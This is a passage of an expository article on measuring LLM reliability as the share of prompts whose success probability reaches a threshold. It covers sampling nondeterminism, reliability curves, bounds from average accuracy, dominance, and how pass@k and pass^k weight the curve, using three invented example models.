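# Measuring LLM reliability as the share of prompts above a success threshold

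## Prompts, repeated runs and average accuracy

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to a request, or prompt. Researchers compare LLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of prompts, each with a rule for scoring a reply as a success or a failure. They usually report the percentage of prompts the model got right. But a model can succeed on a prompt once and fail on it the next time, so a single run doesn't settle whether it gets that prompt right. Researchers can instead run every prompt many times, measure how often the model succeeds on each, and count the prompts on which it succeeds at least, say, 90% of the time. The reliable share is that count divided by the total number of prompts, and 90% is its threshold. Both the reliable share and the ordinary average are calculated from repeated runs.

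### Why the same prompt can succeed and fail

An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks the next token by what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At low temperatures the software nearly always picks the most likely tokens, while at higher temperatures it picks less likely ones more often.

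Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so small differences can grow. Suppose a model starts a maths problem with a sound method in four runs out of five and a flawed one in the fifth. The rest of each response builds on that start, so the final answer will probably be right in about four runs out of five.

Such mixed results can be common. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested models on root cause analysis, which means tracing a fault in a system to its source, and ran two of them, Luna and Sol, three times over the same cases. Depending on the software around the model, Luna solved 32% to 36% of the cases in some passes but not all three. For Sol, the stronger model, the figure was 7% to 8%. With one agent program, Luna's score ranged from 62% to 76% across passes, so a single run could have given either number. Three passes are enough to show that one attempt per case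 can mislead, but they are a coarse test. A case that a model solves nine times in ten will still have mixed results in 27% of sets of three passes.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation between runs but doesn't always eliminate it, even though the software then takes the most likely token every time. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

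The cause is rounding in computer arithmetic. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no individual user controls. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. The change made processing slower. A test workload that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions.

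These rounding effects are tiny and matter mainly when the model's top options have similar probabilities. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, compared token probabilities across repeated runs of four fairly small models and found significant shifts for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, but much smaller ones near 0 or 1. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, likewise attributes the variation that remains at temperature zero to the few items where two options are almost equally likely. Drawing on earlier experiments, it adds that models that reason at length before answering vary most, because an early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning.

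Runs can give different replies without giving different results. For example, a sensible scorer would accept both Queens and New York City as Feynman's birthplace. Two studies measured how much success itself varies between runs at temperature zero. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight tasks and found that accuracy varied by up to 15%. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, compared repeated runs of identical prompts and found that the two results differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The first figure is the largest swing in a whole score, while the second is a rate of disagreement between pairs of runs. Together they suggest that the effect is usually small but occasionally large enough to change a ranking.

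Users of many current models can't set the temperature to zero, so they have to accept variation between runs. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a request that sets a non-default temperature returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and can do so on Haiku 5.5. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal multiple-choice questions, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also rejected a temperature of zero, but GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four other models accepted it.

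### Runs, success probabilities and their average

A run is one attempt by the model at one prompt, which the scorer marks as a success or a failure. The success probability, p, is the chance that a single run on a given prompt succeeds, with the model, its settings and the scorer fixed. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define p this way and stress that it is fixed for a given task, though generally unknown. The outcome can vary from run to run, but p does not change. If 14 runs out of 20 succeed, the observed pass rate is 70%, but p may be somewhat higher or lower.

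A success probability p also describes a model and prompt together, not the prompt alone. The same prompt may have a quite different p with another model, or with the same model at a new temperature or under a stricter scorer. Milletarì and Kundu compare this to a school assignment, which has an intended difficulty but still challenges each student differently.

Average accuracy is the mean of the success probabilities over all the prompts. For n prompts,

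μ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

Average accuracy is also called mean pass rate or pass@1. In a benchmark like *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which has 544 prompts, pass@1 for one prompt is estimated as c/n, where c is the number of correct runs on that prompt and n here is the total number of runs on it. The headline figure is the average of these estimates over all prompts.

A benchmark score estimates μ, the average success probability across prompts. If each prompt is run once and recorded as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the expected value of each entry is that prompt's p, so the mean of the entries is an unbiased estimate of μ. Most users want a correct result on the first try, and Milletarì and Kundu accordingly call single-attempt success a central measure of practical performance.

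The score doesn't measure how the success probabilities spread around their mean. With one run per prompt, a success on a prompt with p = 0.6 is indistinguishable from a success on a prompt with p = 1, so adding more prompts doesn't reveal the spread.

To see why, treat the prompts as random draws from a large pool in which the success probabilities have mean μ and variance v. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of a benchmark score into a part due to which prompts the pool happened to supply and a part due to luck within the runs. With n prompts and one run on each, the first part is v/n. The second is the mean of p(1 − p), divided by n. But the mean of p(1 − p) equals μ(1 − μ) − v, so when the two parts come together v cancels:

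variance of the score = μ(1 − μ) / n.

A pool in which every prompt has the same p and a pool in which every p is either 0 or 1 produce the same distribution of scores if both have mean μ, because each randomly drawn prompt succeeds with probability μ in either pool. Adding more prompts therefore can't distinguish the pools, but running the same prompts again can. In the second pool every prompt repeats its first result, while in the first many don't, unless μ is 0 or 1.

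An evaluator may want the average accuracy for a fixed benchmark, meaning the particular prompts in the test, or for the task population, meaning the wider set of requests those prompts represent. With enough runs of the same prompts, the evaluator can estimate the benchmark average as precisely as needed. More runs can't remove the uncertainty about untested prompts, and, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, they can't correct an unrepresentative choice of prompts.

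### Three models that average 80%

Three invented models on a benchmark of 100 prompts make the problem concrete.

| Model | Success probabilities | Expected successes in one pass | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 on all 100 prompts | 100 × 0.8 = 80 | 80% |
| B | 1 on 80 prompts, 0 on 20 | 80 × 1 + 20 × 0 = 80 | 80% |
| C | 0.95 on 60 prompts, 0.575 on 40 | 60 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.575 = 57 + 23 = 80 | 80% |

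Model A has the same chance of solving each prompt, and neither success nor failure is ever certain. Model B always solves 80 of the prompts and never solves the other 20. Model C is very likely to solve each of 60 prompts and solves the remaining 40 slightly more than half the time, which is probably closer to how real models perform.

If you send any of these models one prompt picked at random from the hundred, your chance of success is 80%. The difference between them matters when you need a particular prompt to work every day. With Model B, you can find out which 20 prompts to avoid or give to someone else, and rely on the rest. Model A has no prompts you can rely on in this way, because each one works most of the time but may fail tomorrow. With Model C, it would help to know which group your prompt falls in, which you can't work out from the average.

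### The complaint about averages, and what "reliable" means

Several researchers object to treating average accuracy as a measure of reliability. In *New Paper*, a 2026 post announcing their study of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan object that evaluators judge agents on one number, the average success rate. People who call a coworker reliable also mean, among other things, that the coworker won't get something right today and the same thing wrong tomorrow. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on the same study, applies the point to a single task: an agent that succeeds on it 70% of the time does not reliably succeed on it. The comment adds that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, like Model B, from one that fails on different tasks each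 run, like Model A, and that only the first kind of failure allows a targeted fix. Rabanser and colleagues concede that a high enough average would resolve the problem. For high-stakes autonomous work, they put that average at 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that LLM agents are on course to reach it. An average of 80% seems to me clearly too low for that concession to matter.

The older meanings of "reliability" differ, however. In engineering, it concerns operation without failure. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the American National Standards Institute's definition of software reliability, which is the probability of failure-free operation over a specified period in a specified environment. For LLMs, the paper replaces the period with a number of future tasks,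 in the mix that users actually send. Reliability in this sense is a forecast about those tasks, whereas accuracy describes results on an existing dataset, and the two can give very different impressions of a model. For example, a model with a 99% chance of success on each of 100 independent tasks has only about a 37% chance of completing them all without a failure.

Princeton University starts from a similar engineering definition and divides reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limits on the harm that failures cause.

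In psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and traits, reliability is a property of the measurement: a score is reliable if measuring again gives much the same score. Papers on LLMs use the word this way too. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), for example, two authors labelled model behaviour independently, and their 92.2% agreement on one set of decisions is offered as evidence that the measurements are reliable. A score can be reliable in this sense even if the model is not reliable at the task. Model B scores exactly 80 every time it takes the benchmark, so a psychometrician would call its score perfectly reliable, even though the model fails one prompt in five on every run.

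The reliable share is based on a much simplified version of what engineers mean by reliability. A model counts as reliable on a prompt if its probability of success on that prompt reaches the chosen threshold. The definition does not include how often users send the prompt or how much damage a failure would do.

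## How the reliable share is defined and what the average says about it

For a benchmark of n prompts with success probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the reliable share at a threshold τ is

R(τ) = (number of prompts with pᵢ ≥ τ) / n.

For a task population, R(τ) is the chance that a randomly drawn prompt has a success probability of at least τ. The reliability curve plots R(τ) for every threshold from 0 to 1. The curve never rises as τ increases, because a higher threshold can only disqualify prompts. On a fixed benchmark it falls in steps, one at each success probability found among the prompts.

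The three invented models with an average accuracy of 80% have very different curves.

| Model | R(0.5) | R(0.75) | R(0.9) | R(0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.8 on all prompts | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B: 1 on 80 prompts, 0 on 20 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| C: 0.95 on 60 prompts, 0.575 on 40 | 100% | 60% | 60% | 0% |

Model A is the best of the three if you need a 75% chance of success on each prompt, but the worst if you need 90%, where Model B is the best. Model C ties with Model A at the lowest threshold, ranks last at 75% and ranks second at 90%.

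The words "at least" in the definition matter when a success probability equals the threshold. At τ = 0.8, all of Model A's prompts count, but none would if the rule were "more than 0.8".

### Where the measure comes from

The idea of plotting a share against a threshold is older than LLMs. Dolan and Moré proposed it in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* for programs that solve mathematical optimization problems. Evaluators sometimes compared such programs by their average or total result, which a few problems could dominate. A performance profile instead plots the distribution of results over all problems.

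*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends performance profiles for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, for example by playing Atari games. The preferred version plots the fraction of individual runs that score above each level. This is informative for game scores, but if every run scores 0 or 1, the fraction above any level between 0 and 1 is always the average accuracy, and the profile is a flat line. The reliable share corresponds to another version the paper discusses, which averages the runs on each task and then counts the tasks above each level. Agarwal and colleagues warn that this version's estimates are biased, which matters most when there are few runs.

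*Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines G-Pass@k as the probability that at least a fraction τ of k runs succeed, averaged over the questions. The paper borrows the idea of a tolerance threshold from mean average precision, a standard score for object detection in images. G-Pass@k applies the threshold to the number of successes in k runs, whereas R(τ) applies it to the underlying success probability. With k = 16 and τ = 0.9, for example, a model needs 15 successes out of 16. Model A, at p = 0.8, scores about 14% on G-Pass@k, even though none of its prompts reaches a success probability of 0.9. The difference shrinks as k grows, because the observed fraction of successes gets closer to p.

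*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) defines the reliable share itself, under the name Cover@τ. The paper addresses a dispute over whether reinforcement learning lets LLMs solve new problems. Researchers in that dispute often counted a problem as solvable if one of many attempts succeeded. Dragoi and colleagues objected that a model will eventually guess a short numerical answer, and they proposed requiring a stated fraction of attempts to succeed instead. Their verbal definition uses the proportion of generated answers that are correct, while their formula uses each problem's success probability and is identical to R(τ). They developed the measure independently of Liu and colleagues, who concentrated on thresholds from 0.5 to 1. Dragoi and colleagues wanted to examine low thresholds such as 0.2 as well as high ones such as 0.8.

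Later papers use the same definition under other names. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, call it reliability coverage and define it for a population of prompts. They warn that this could be confused with the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, which some authors call "coverage". Faghih and colleagues write it as R(τ) and call its plot the reliability curve, but they measure the chance of success across different wordings of a request, not across repeated runs of one wording. The mathematics is the same because it needs only one number between 0 and 1 for each request.

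### The average as the area under the curve

Average accuracy equals the area under the reliability curve. A prompt with success probability p counts as reliable at every threshold up to p and at none above it. Plotting 1 where the prompt counts as reliable and 0 where it doesn't gives a rectangle of height 1 and width p, which has area p. The reliability curve is the average of these plots over all the prompts, so the area under it is the average of the p's.

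In symbols, let 1{pᵢ ≥ τ} equal 1 when pᵢ is at least τ and 0 otherwise. Then

∫₀¹ R(τ) dτ = (1/n) Σᵢ ∫₀¹ 1{pᵢ ≥ τ} dτ = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ = μ.

Dragoi and colleagues and Faghih and colleagues both prove this identity. The three models confirm it:

- Model A's curve has height 1 up to 0.8, so its area is 0.8.
- Model B's curve has height 0.8 all the way to 1, so its area is also 0.8.
- Model C's curve has height 1 up to 0.575 and height 0.6 from there to 0.95, so its area is 0.575 + 0.6 × 0.375 = 0.575 + 0.225 = 0.8.

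The thresholds run from 0 to 1, so the area under the curve equals its average height. Average accuracy is therefore the reliable share averaged over all thresholds with equal weight. For a user who needs 90% reliability, nine-tenths of that weight falls on thresholds that are too low. Raising a prompt's success probability from 0.05 to 0.25 improves the average as much as raising it from 0.75 to 0.95, but only the second increase makes the prompt reliable enough for this user.

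An evaluator can reduce this problem by averaging over a narrower band of thresholds. Cakiroglu and colleagues define a restricted area, which is the area under the curve between a lower and an upper threshold, divided by the distance between the two thresholds. For a set of geometry problems, they chose the band from 0.05 to 0.30 before scoring the test. Liu and colleagues average their own score over the upper half of the range, from 0.5 to 1.

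The choice of band can change the result as much as the choice of a single threshold. Between 0.5 and 1, Model B averages 80%, while A and C both average 60%. Between 0.9 and 1, B still averages 80%, but C falls to 30% and A to 0%. C averages 30% because its 60 good prompts have a success rate of 0.95, which meets the thresholds in only half of that band.

### The two ends of the curve

At a threshold of 0, every prompt qualifies, even one the model never solves, so R(0) is always 100%. Just above 0, R is the share of prompts on which the model has any chance of success, which Faghih and colleagues call the latent share. R(1) is the share on which the model never fails, which they call the reliable share. They use that term only for a threshold of 1, so their reliable shares are not comparable with shares measured at a threshold of 0.9.

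The curve's height near the left end is the share of prompts a model can solve at least occasionally, which Dragoi and colleagues call breadth. Its height at high thresholds is the share the model solves dependably, which they call depth. The difference between the two ends is the share of prompts on which the outcome varies. Model B's curve is at 80% at both ends, so its outcome doesn't vary on any prompt. The curves for Models A and C fall from 100% to 0%, so their outcomes vary on every prompt. A and C also have the same average, yet their curves differ by 60 percentage points at a threshold of 0.9.

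The exact ends are also less informative than they seem. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the software discards unlikely tokens, a model that samples its replies has at least a tiny chance of answering almost any prompt correctly, and some chance of answering it wrongly. Taken literally, the left end is therefore close to 100% and the right end close to 0% for good and bad models alike. Guessing can also raise the left end by giving a model more than a tiny chance of success. One set of probability problems that Dragoi and colleagues used had only 30 different answers, so picking one at random would succeed about 3% of the time.

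In practice, researchers report the share of prompts that a model solved in at least one trial and the share it solved in every trial, and both depend on the number of trials. As Faghih and colleagues note about their wordings, further tests can move a request out of the "always" or "never" group but not back into it. A threshold slightly below 1, such as 0.99, avoids this problem in principle, because a prompt can qualify despite an occasional failure.

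### How far the average limits the reliable share

Often the only published figure is the average accuracy μ, which limits the reliable share at a given threshold but doesn't determine it.

For the upper limit, suppose a fraction R(τ) of the prompts qualifies. Each of those prompts has a success probability of at least τ, and the rest have at least 0. The average is therefore at least τ × R(τ), which gives

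R(τ) ≤ μ / τ.

If μ/τ is greater than 1, the limit is simply 100%.

For the lower limit, each qualifying prompt has a success probability of at most 1, and every other prompt has less than τ. The average is therefore at most R(τ) + τ(1 − R(τ)). Rearranging gives, for any τ below 1,

R(τ) ≥ (μ − τ) / (1 − τ).

If the right-hand side is negative, the limit is 0.

These are two standard results in probability, Markov's inequality and its reverse. Boston University's course notes *Probabilistic Inequalities* (2025) illustrate the reverse inequality with a quiz marked out of 100. If the average mark is 75, at most half the students can have scored 50 or less. If more than half had, the average would be below 75 even if everyone else scored 100. Similarly, a model with an average accuracy of 75% can have a success probability of 0.5 or less on at most half its prompts.

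If μ = 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, the lower limit is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, and the upper limit is 100% because 0.8/0.5 is more than 1. So the model must solve at least 60% of prompts at least half the time. A model close to that minimum would always solve about 60 prompts in 100 and solve the other 40 slightly less than half the time.

With an average success rate of 80% and a threshold of 0.9, the reliable share can be anywhere from 0% to about 89%. The lower formula gives (0.8 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = −1, so the lower limit is 0, and the upper limit is 0.8/0.9. Model A, with 0.8 on every prompt, has a reliable share of 0%. Another model with the same average could have p = 0.9 on 88 of 100 prompts, which gives a reliable share of 88%. Those prompts would account for 79.2 of the 80 expected successes, and the remaining 0.8 would be too little for an 89th prompt to reach the threshold.

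The same calculation for higher averages gives these ranges.

| Average accuracy | R(0.5) | R(0.75) | R(0.9) | R(0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60–100% | 20–100% | 0–89% | 0–81% |
| 90% | 80–100% | 60–100% | 0–100% | 0–91% |
| 95% | 90–100% | 80–100% | 50–100% | 0–96% |
| 99% | 98–100% | 96–100% | 90–100% | 0–100% |

The average is most useful for thresholds well below it. A model can't average 95% while failing half the time on many prompts, because the other prompts can't exceed 100% to compensate. But once the threshold is above the average, every prompt could fall slightly short of it, so the reliable share could be 0. The range of possible reliable shares is widest when the threshold equals the average. At least one prompt must then reach the threshold, but in a large benchmark one prompt is close to 0% of the total.

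The lower limit also gives the average that would guarantee a desired reliable share. To be certain that a share s of the prompts reaches the threshold τ, you need

1 − μ ≤ (1 − s)(1 − τ).

The left-hand side is the model's average failure rate. If you accept unreliable results on 10% of prompts and a failure rate of up to 10% on each of the others, the average failure rate must be at most 10% of 10%, or 1%, to guarantee this. An average success rate of 99% therefore guarantees that at least 90% of prompts reach a success probability of 0.9. Guaranteeing that 99% of prompts reach 0.99 requires an average of 99.99%. At 99.9%, the lowest average that Rabanser and colleagues considered high enough for high-stakes work, at least 90% of prompts must reach 0.99.

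A model can meet such a target with a much lower average. Model B reaches a threshold of 0.99 on 80% of prompts with an average of 80%, but guaranteeing that result would take an average of 99.8%. According to Boston University's notes, the bound from Markov's inequality can be very close to the true value or very far from it, and you can't tell which without knowing more about the distribution. For an LLM, that means measuring how the success probabilities vary between prompts.

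The reliable share at one threshold also limits the average accuracy only to a range, so it can't replace the average. If you know only that R(0.9) is 60%, the average could be anywhere from 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% to 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 96%.

### Dominance and crossing curves

Two models are easy to compare if one's reliability curve is never below the other's and is somewhere above it. The model with the higher curve dominates the other, a relation economists and statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. The dominant model has at least as large a reliable share at every threshold, and its average accuracy is higher because the area under its curve is larger. Dragoi and colleagues prove that it also does at least as well on pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs, for every k.

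Dominance depends on how many prompts are reliable, not on which ones. A second version of Model B could also always solve 80 prompts and never solve the other 20, but with a different set of 20. The two versions would have identical curves, yet a user who sends the same prompt every day may find that one version always solves it and the other never does.

If two models have the same average, their curves are either identical or cross. The average is the area under the curve, so a curve that was above the other at some thresholds and below it at none would have a higher average. Model A's curve, for example, is 20 points above Model B's up to a threshold of 0.8 and 80 points below it at higher thresholds. The preferred model is therefore most likely to depend on the threshold when the models' average accuracies are nearly equal.

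Faghih and colleagues prove that when two curves have equal averages and cross only once, the model with the higher curve above the crossing is at least as likely to succeed on all of k attempts, and no more likely to succeed on at least one, for every k. Model B is therefore the better choice if every attempt must work, and Model A is better if one success is enough.

Agarwal and colleagues report that in reinforcement learning benchmarks with many tasks, one method rarely dominates another, and their profiles often cross several times. They conclude that finer comparisons need a summary number, but add that rankings can change depending on which one is used.

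### Measuring the area between crossing curves

Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure for crossing curves that they call the excess area. For models X and Y, it is the area between the curves where X's is higher:

E(X, Y) = ∫₀¹ max(R_X(τ) − R_Y(τ), 0) dτ.

Thresholds at which X trails Y count only toward E(Y, X). Model A leads Model B by 0.2 over a range of thresholds 0.8 wide, so E(A, B) = 0.16. Model B leads by 0.8 over the remaining 0.2, so E(B, A) is also 0.16.

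Dragoi and colleagues give a similar example, with one model at p = 0.5 on every problem and another at p = 1 on half the problems and 0 on the rest. Each has an excess area of 0.25 over the other, and they take this equality as a sign of similar performance. But the equality follows from the averages alone. Subtracting one excess area from the other gives the difference between the full areas under the two curves:

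E(X, Y) − E(Y, X) = μ_X − μ_Y.

Any two models with the same average will therefore tie on excess area, however differently they behave. The size of that area still shows how far apart their curves are, but not which model is preferable. To judge that, you need to know which thresholds matter.

*Almost Dominance* (2023) describes a similar comparison from economics, which Leshno and Levy published in 2002. They divide the area where the supposedly better option is behind by the total area between the curves. If the result is no more than a chosen tolerance, which must be below one half, that option "almost" dominates the other. When the averages are equal, the ratio is one half, so neither model can almost dominate the other. Suppose an improved Model B always solves 85 prompts instead of 80. It is now behind Model A by 0.15 up to a threshold of 0.8, an area of 0.12, and ahead by 0.85 after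 that, an area of 0.17. The ratio is 0.12/0.29, or about 41%, so the improved model almost dominates A at a tolerance of 45% but not at 5%.

Dragoi and colleagues rank more than two models by averaging each model's excess area over all the others. The three invented models get the following scores.

| Model | Excess over A | Excess over B | Excess over C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.125 |
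| B | 0.16 | – | 0.115 | 0.1375 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.115 | – | 0.1025 |

Model B ranks first by mean excess area because its curve differs most from the other two, although all three models have the same average accuracy and every pair ties on excess area. When averages are equal, mean excess area measures only how much a model's curve differs from its competitors' curves, which is a poor reason to rank the model higher.

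The ranking also depends on which models are in the comparison. Adding an exact copy of Model B moves the original from first place to last, even though its performance hasn't changed. Its mean falls to about 0.092 because it has no excess over its copy, while Model A's mean rises to about 0.137 and Model C's to about 0.107.

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) uses a related method to rank LLMs. It compares each model with all the others and puts the one with the lowest overall violation ratio first. This avoids having to choose a tolerance for almost dominance, which is useful because no single tolerance is likely to order many models consistently. The drawback is that each model's score still depends on which models it is compared with. The reliable share at a fixed threshold avoids this problem, so Model B's share at 0.9 is 80% whatever else is in the comparison.

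## How the reliable share relates to pass@k, pass^k and majority voting

Evaluators who run each prompt several times often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Both scores are weighted averages of the reliability curve over all thresholds, so neither has an explicit threshold, and k determines which thresholds count most.

### Where the two scores come from

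Pass@k comes from code generation, where Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019 to evaluate programs translated from pseudocode. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) then applied it to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. The paper's benchmark has 164 programming problems with unit tests, which automatically check that a program behaves as specified. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% at least once with 100 attempts at each.

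A high pass@k is most useful when something can pick out the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training. It solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt, and 77.5% had at least one correct program among 100 attempts. When the researchers ignored the unit tests and chose the program with the highest average log-probability per token, only 44.5% of the problems were solved.

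*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where one success among several failures is of little use. It tested agents that handle retail orders and airline bookings for simulated customers. (The τ stands for tool, agent and user, not for a threshold.) GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸), so its success probabilities must have varied widely between tasks. Later agent benchmarks such as *T1-Bench* (2026) report both pass@k and pass^k.

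### Estimating them from n runs

If runs are independent, a prompt with success probability p has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)^k and a pass^k of p^k. The benchmark score is the average over prompts. Since p is unknown, evaluators run each prompt n times, with n at least k, and count the successes, c. The standard estimates for one prompt are

pass@k ≈ 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

pass^k ≈ (c choose k) / (n choose k),

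where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k of the n runs. The second formula gives the fraction of those groups in which every run succeeded, and the first gives the fraction with at least one success. With 14 successes in 20 runs, for example, there are 15,504 possible groups of five. All five runs succeeded in 2,002 of them, so the estimate of pass^5 is 12.9%. Only six groups contain no success at all, so the estimate of pass@5 is 99.96%. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average over repeated evaluations.

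A common shortcut is to replace p with the observed pass rate c/n, which gives 0.7⁵ = 16.8% for pass^5 in the same example. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this is equivalent to drawing runs with replacement, so one successful run can count several times, and that it overestimates pass^k on average. The shortcut also underestimates pass@k, and Chen and colleagues found that the gap didn't fully close even when the number of runs was more than five times k. The blog post *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) gives the shortcut as the definition of pass^k. Its example is an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time, with a pass^3 of 34.3%. If the 70% came from 100 runs of one request, the unbiased estimate would be 33.9%, so the shortcut would make little difference. With seven successes in ten runs, the unbiased estimate would be 29.2%.

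A larger error comes from applying either formula to a benchmark's average accuracy. Models A and B both average 80%, so the formula gives both a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or 32.8%. That is correct for Model A, but Model B's pass^5 is 80% because it always solves the same 80 of its 100 prompts. Milletarì and Kundu therefore calculate the score for each task before averaging. Raising the average to the power k gives the lowest pass^k that a model with that average could have. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that applying the pass@k formula to the average gives the highest possible pass@k.

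The average success rate raised to the power k is the chance of succeeding on k prompts drawn independently at random, however the success probabilities vary. If an airline's agent handles 70% of requests correctly, there is a 34.3% chance that it handles three randomly chosen requests correctly. Pass^3 instead measures how often three attempts at the same request all succeed.

### Two ways of weighting the reliability curve

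For a single prompt, p^k can be written as an integral of its own derivative:

p^k = ∫₀ᵖ kτ^(k−1) dτ = ∫₀¹ kτ^(k−1) 1{p ≥ τ} dτ.

As with the area under the curve, averaging 1{p ≥ τ} over all prompts gives the reliable share, so

pass^k = ∫₀¹ kτ^(k−1) R(τ) dτ.

The same steps applied to 1 − (1 − p)^k give the result that Dragoi and colleagues prove for pass@k:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) R(τ) dτ.

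In each case the weights integrate to 1. At k = 1 every threshold has the same weight, so both scores reduce to average accuracy, which is the area under the curve. As k increases, the weight shifts toward low thresholds in pass@k and toward high thresholds in pass^k. At k = 5, a threshold of 0.9 has a weight of about 3.3 in pass^k and 0.0005 in pass@k.

| k | Half of pass@k's weight is below | Half of pass^k's weight is above | Share of pass^k's weight above 0.9 |
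|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 19% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 88% |

Choosing k therefore sets a threshold only approximately. Pass^5 puts most of its weight on thresholds between about 0.8 and 1, but a prompt with p = 0.8 still contributes 0.33 to the score, and one with p = 0.9 contributes only 0.59. For a user who needs 90% reliability, the reliable share would count the first prompt as 0 and the second as 1. No value of k gives pass^k such a sharp cutoff. At best, with k around 10, about 40% of its weight falls between 0.85 and 0.95. As k grows further, the weight moves towards 1 and, as Faghih and colleagues point out, pass^k approaches the share of prompts that never fail. Pass@k approaches the share with any chance of success.

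The best sampling temperature can also depend on k. For one version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Higher temperatures make the attempts more varied, which helps when only one has to succeed.

A published pass^k also narrows the range of possible reliable shares. Every prompt that reaches the threshold contributes at least τ^k to the pass^k average, so R(τ) can't exceed pass^k/τ^k. If we take GPT-4o's retail figures at face value, at most 0.25/0.9⁸ = 58% of the tasks had a success probability of 0.9 or higher, compared with an upper limit of 68% from the 61% average alone. The argument from the previous section gives a lower limit of R(τ) ≥ (pass^k − τ^k)/(1 − τ^k), so at least 17% of the tasks had a success probability of 0.75 or higher. The average alone would give a lower limit of zero.

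### Why equal averages can lead to opposite rankings

The three invented models get these scores.

| Model | Average | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass^20 | R(0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.8 on all prompts | 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| B: 1 on 80 prompts, 0 on 20 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| C: 0.95 on 60 prompts, 0.575 on 40 | 80% | 99.4% | 48.9% | 21.5% | 60% |

Pass@5 ranks them A, C, B, and pass^5 ranks them B, C, A. Model C's drop from 48.9% to 21.5% shows why pass^k can't replace the reliable share. Its success probability of 0.95 on 60 prompts is above the 0.9 threshold, but requiring 20 successes in a row is much stricter.

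The reversed order is an example of the single-crossing result of Faghih and colleagues. If two models have equal average success rates and their curves cross once, the model whose curve is higher at thresholds above the crossing has the higher pass^k, and the other has the higher pass@k, for every k of 2 or more.

This result follows from how each metric weights the thresholds. Because the averages are equal, the area by which one model leads at high thresholds equals the area by which it trails at low ones. Pass^k gives every threshold above the crossing more weight than any threshold below it, so the lead outweighs the deficit. Pass@k gives more weight to the thresholds below the crossing, so it favors the other model. The curves of any two of the three invented models cross once, so both rankings stay the same for every k above 1. If two curves cross several times, the result does not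 apply, and the preferred model may depend on k.

At k = 2 the trade-off is exact. For any success probability, 1 − (1 − p)² + p² = 2p, and averaging over prompts gives

pass@2 + pass^2 = 2μ.

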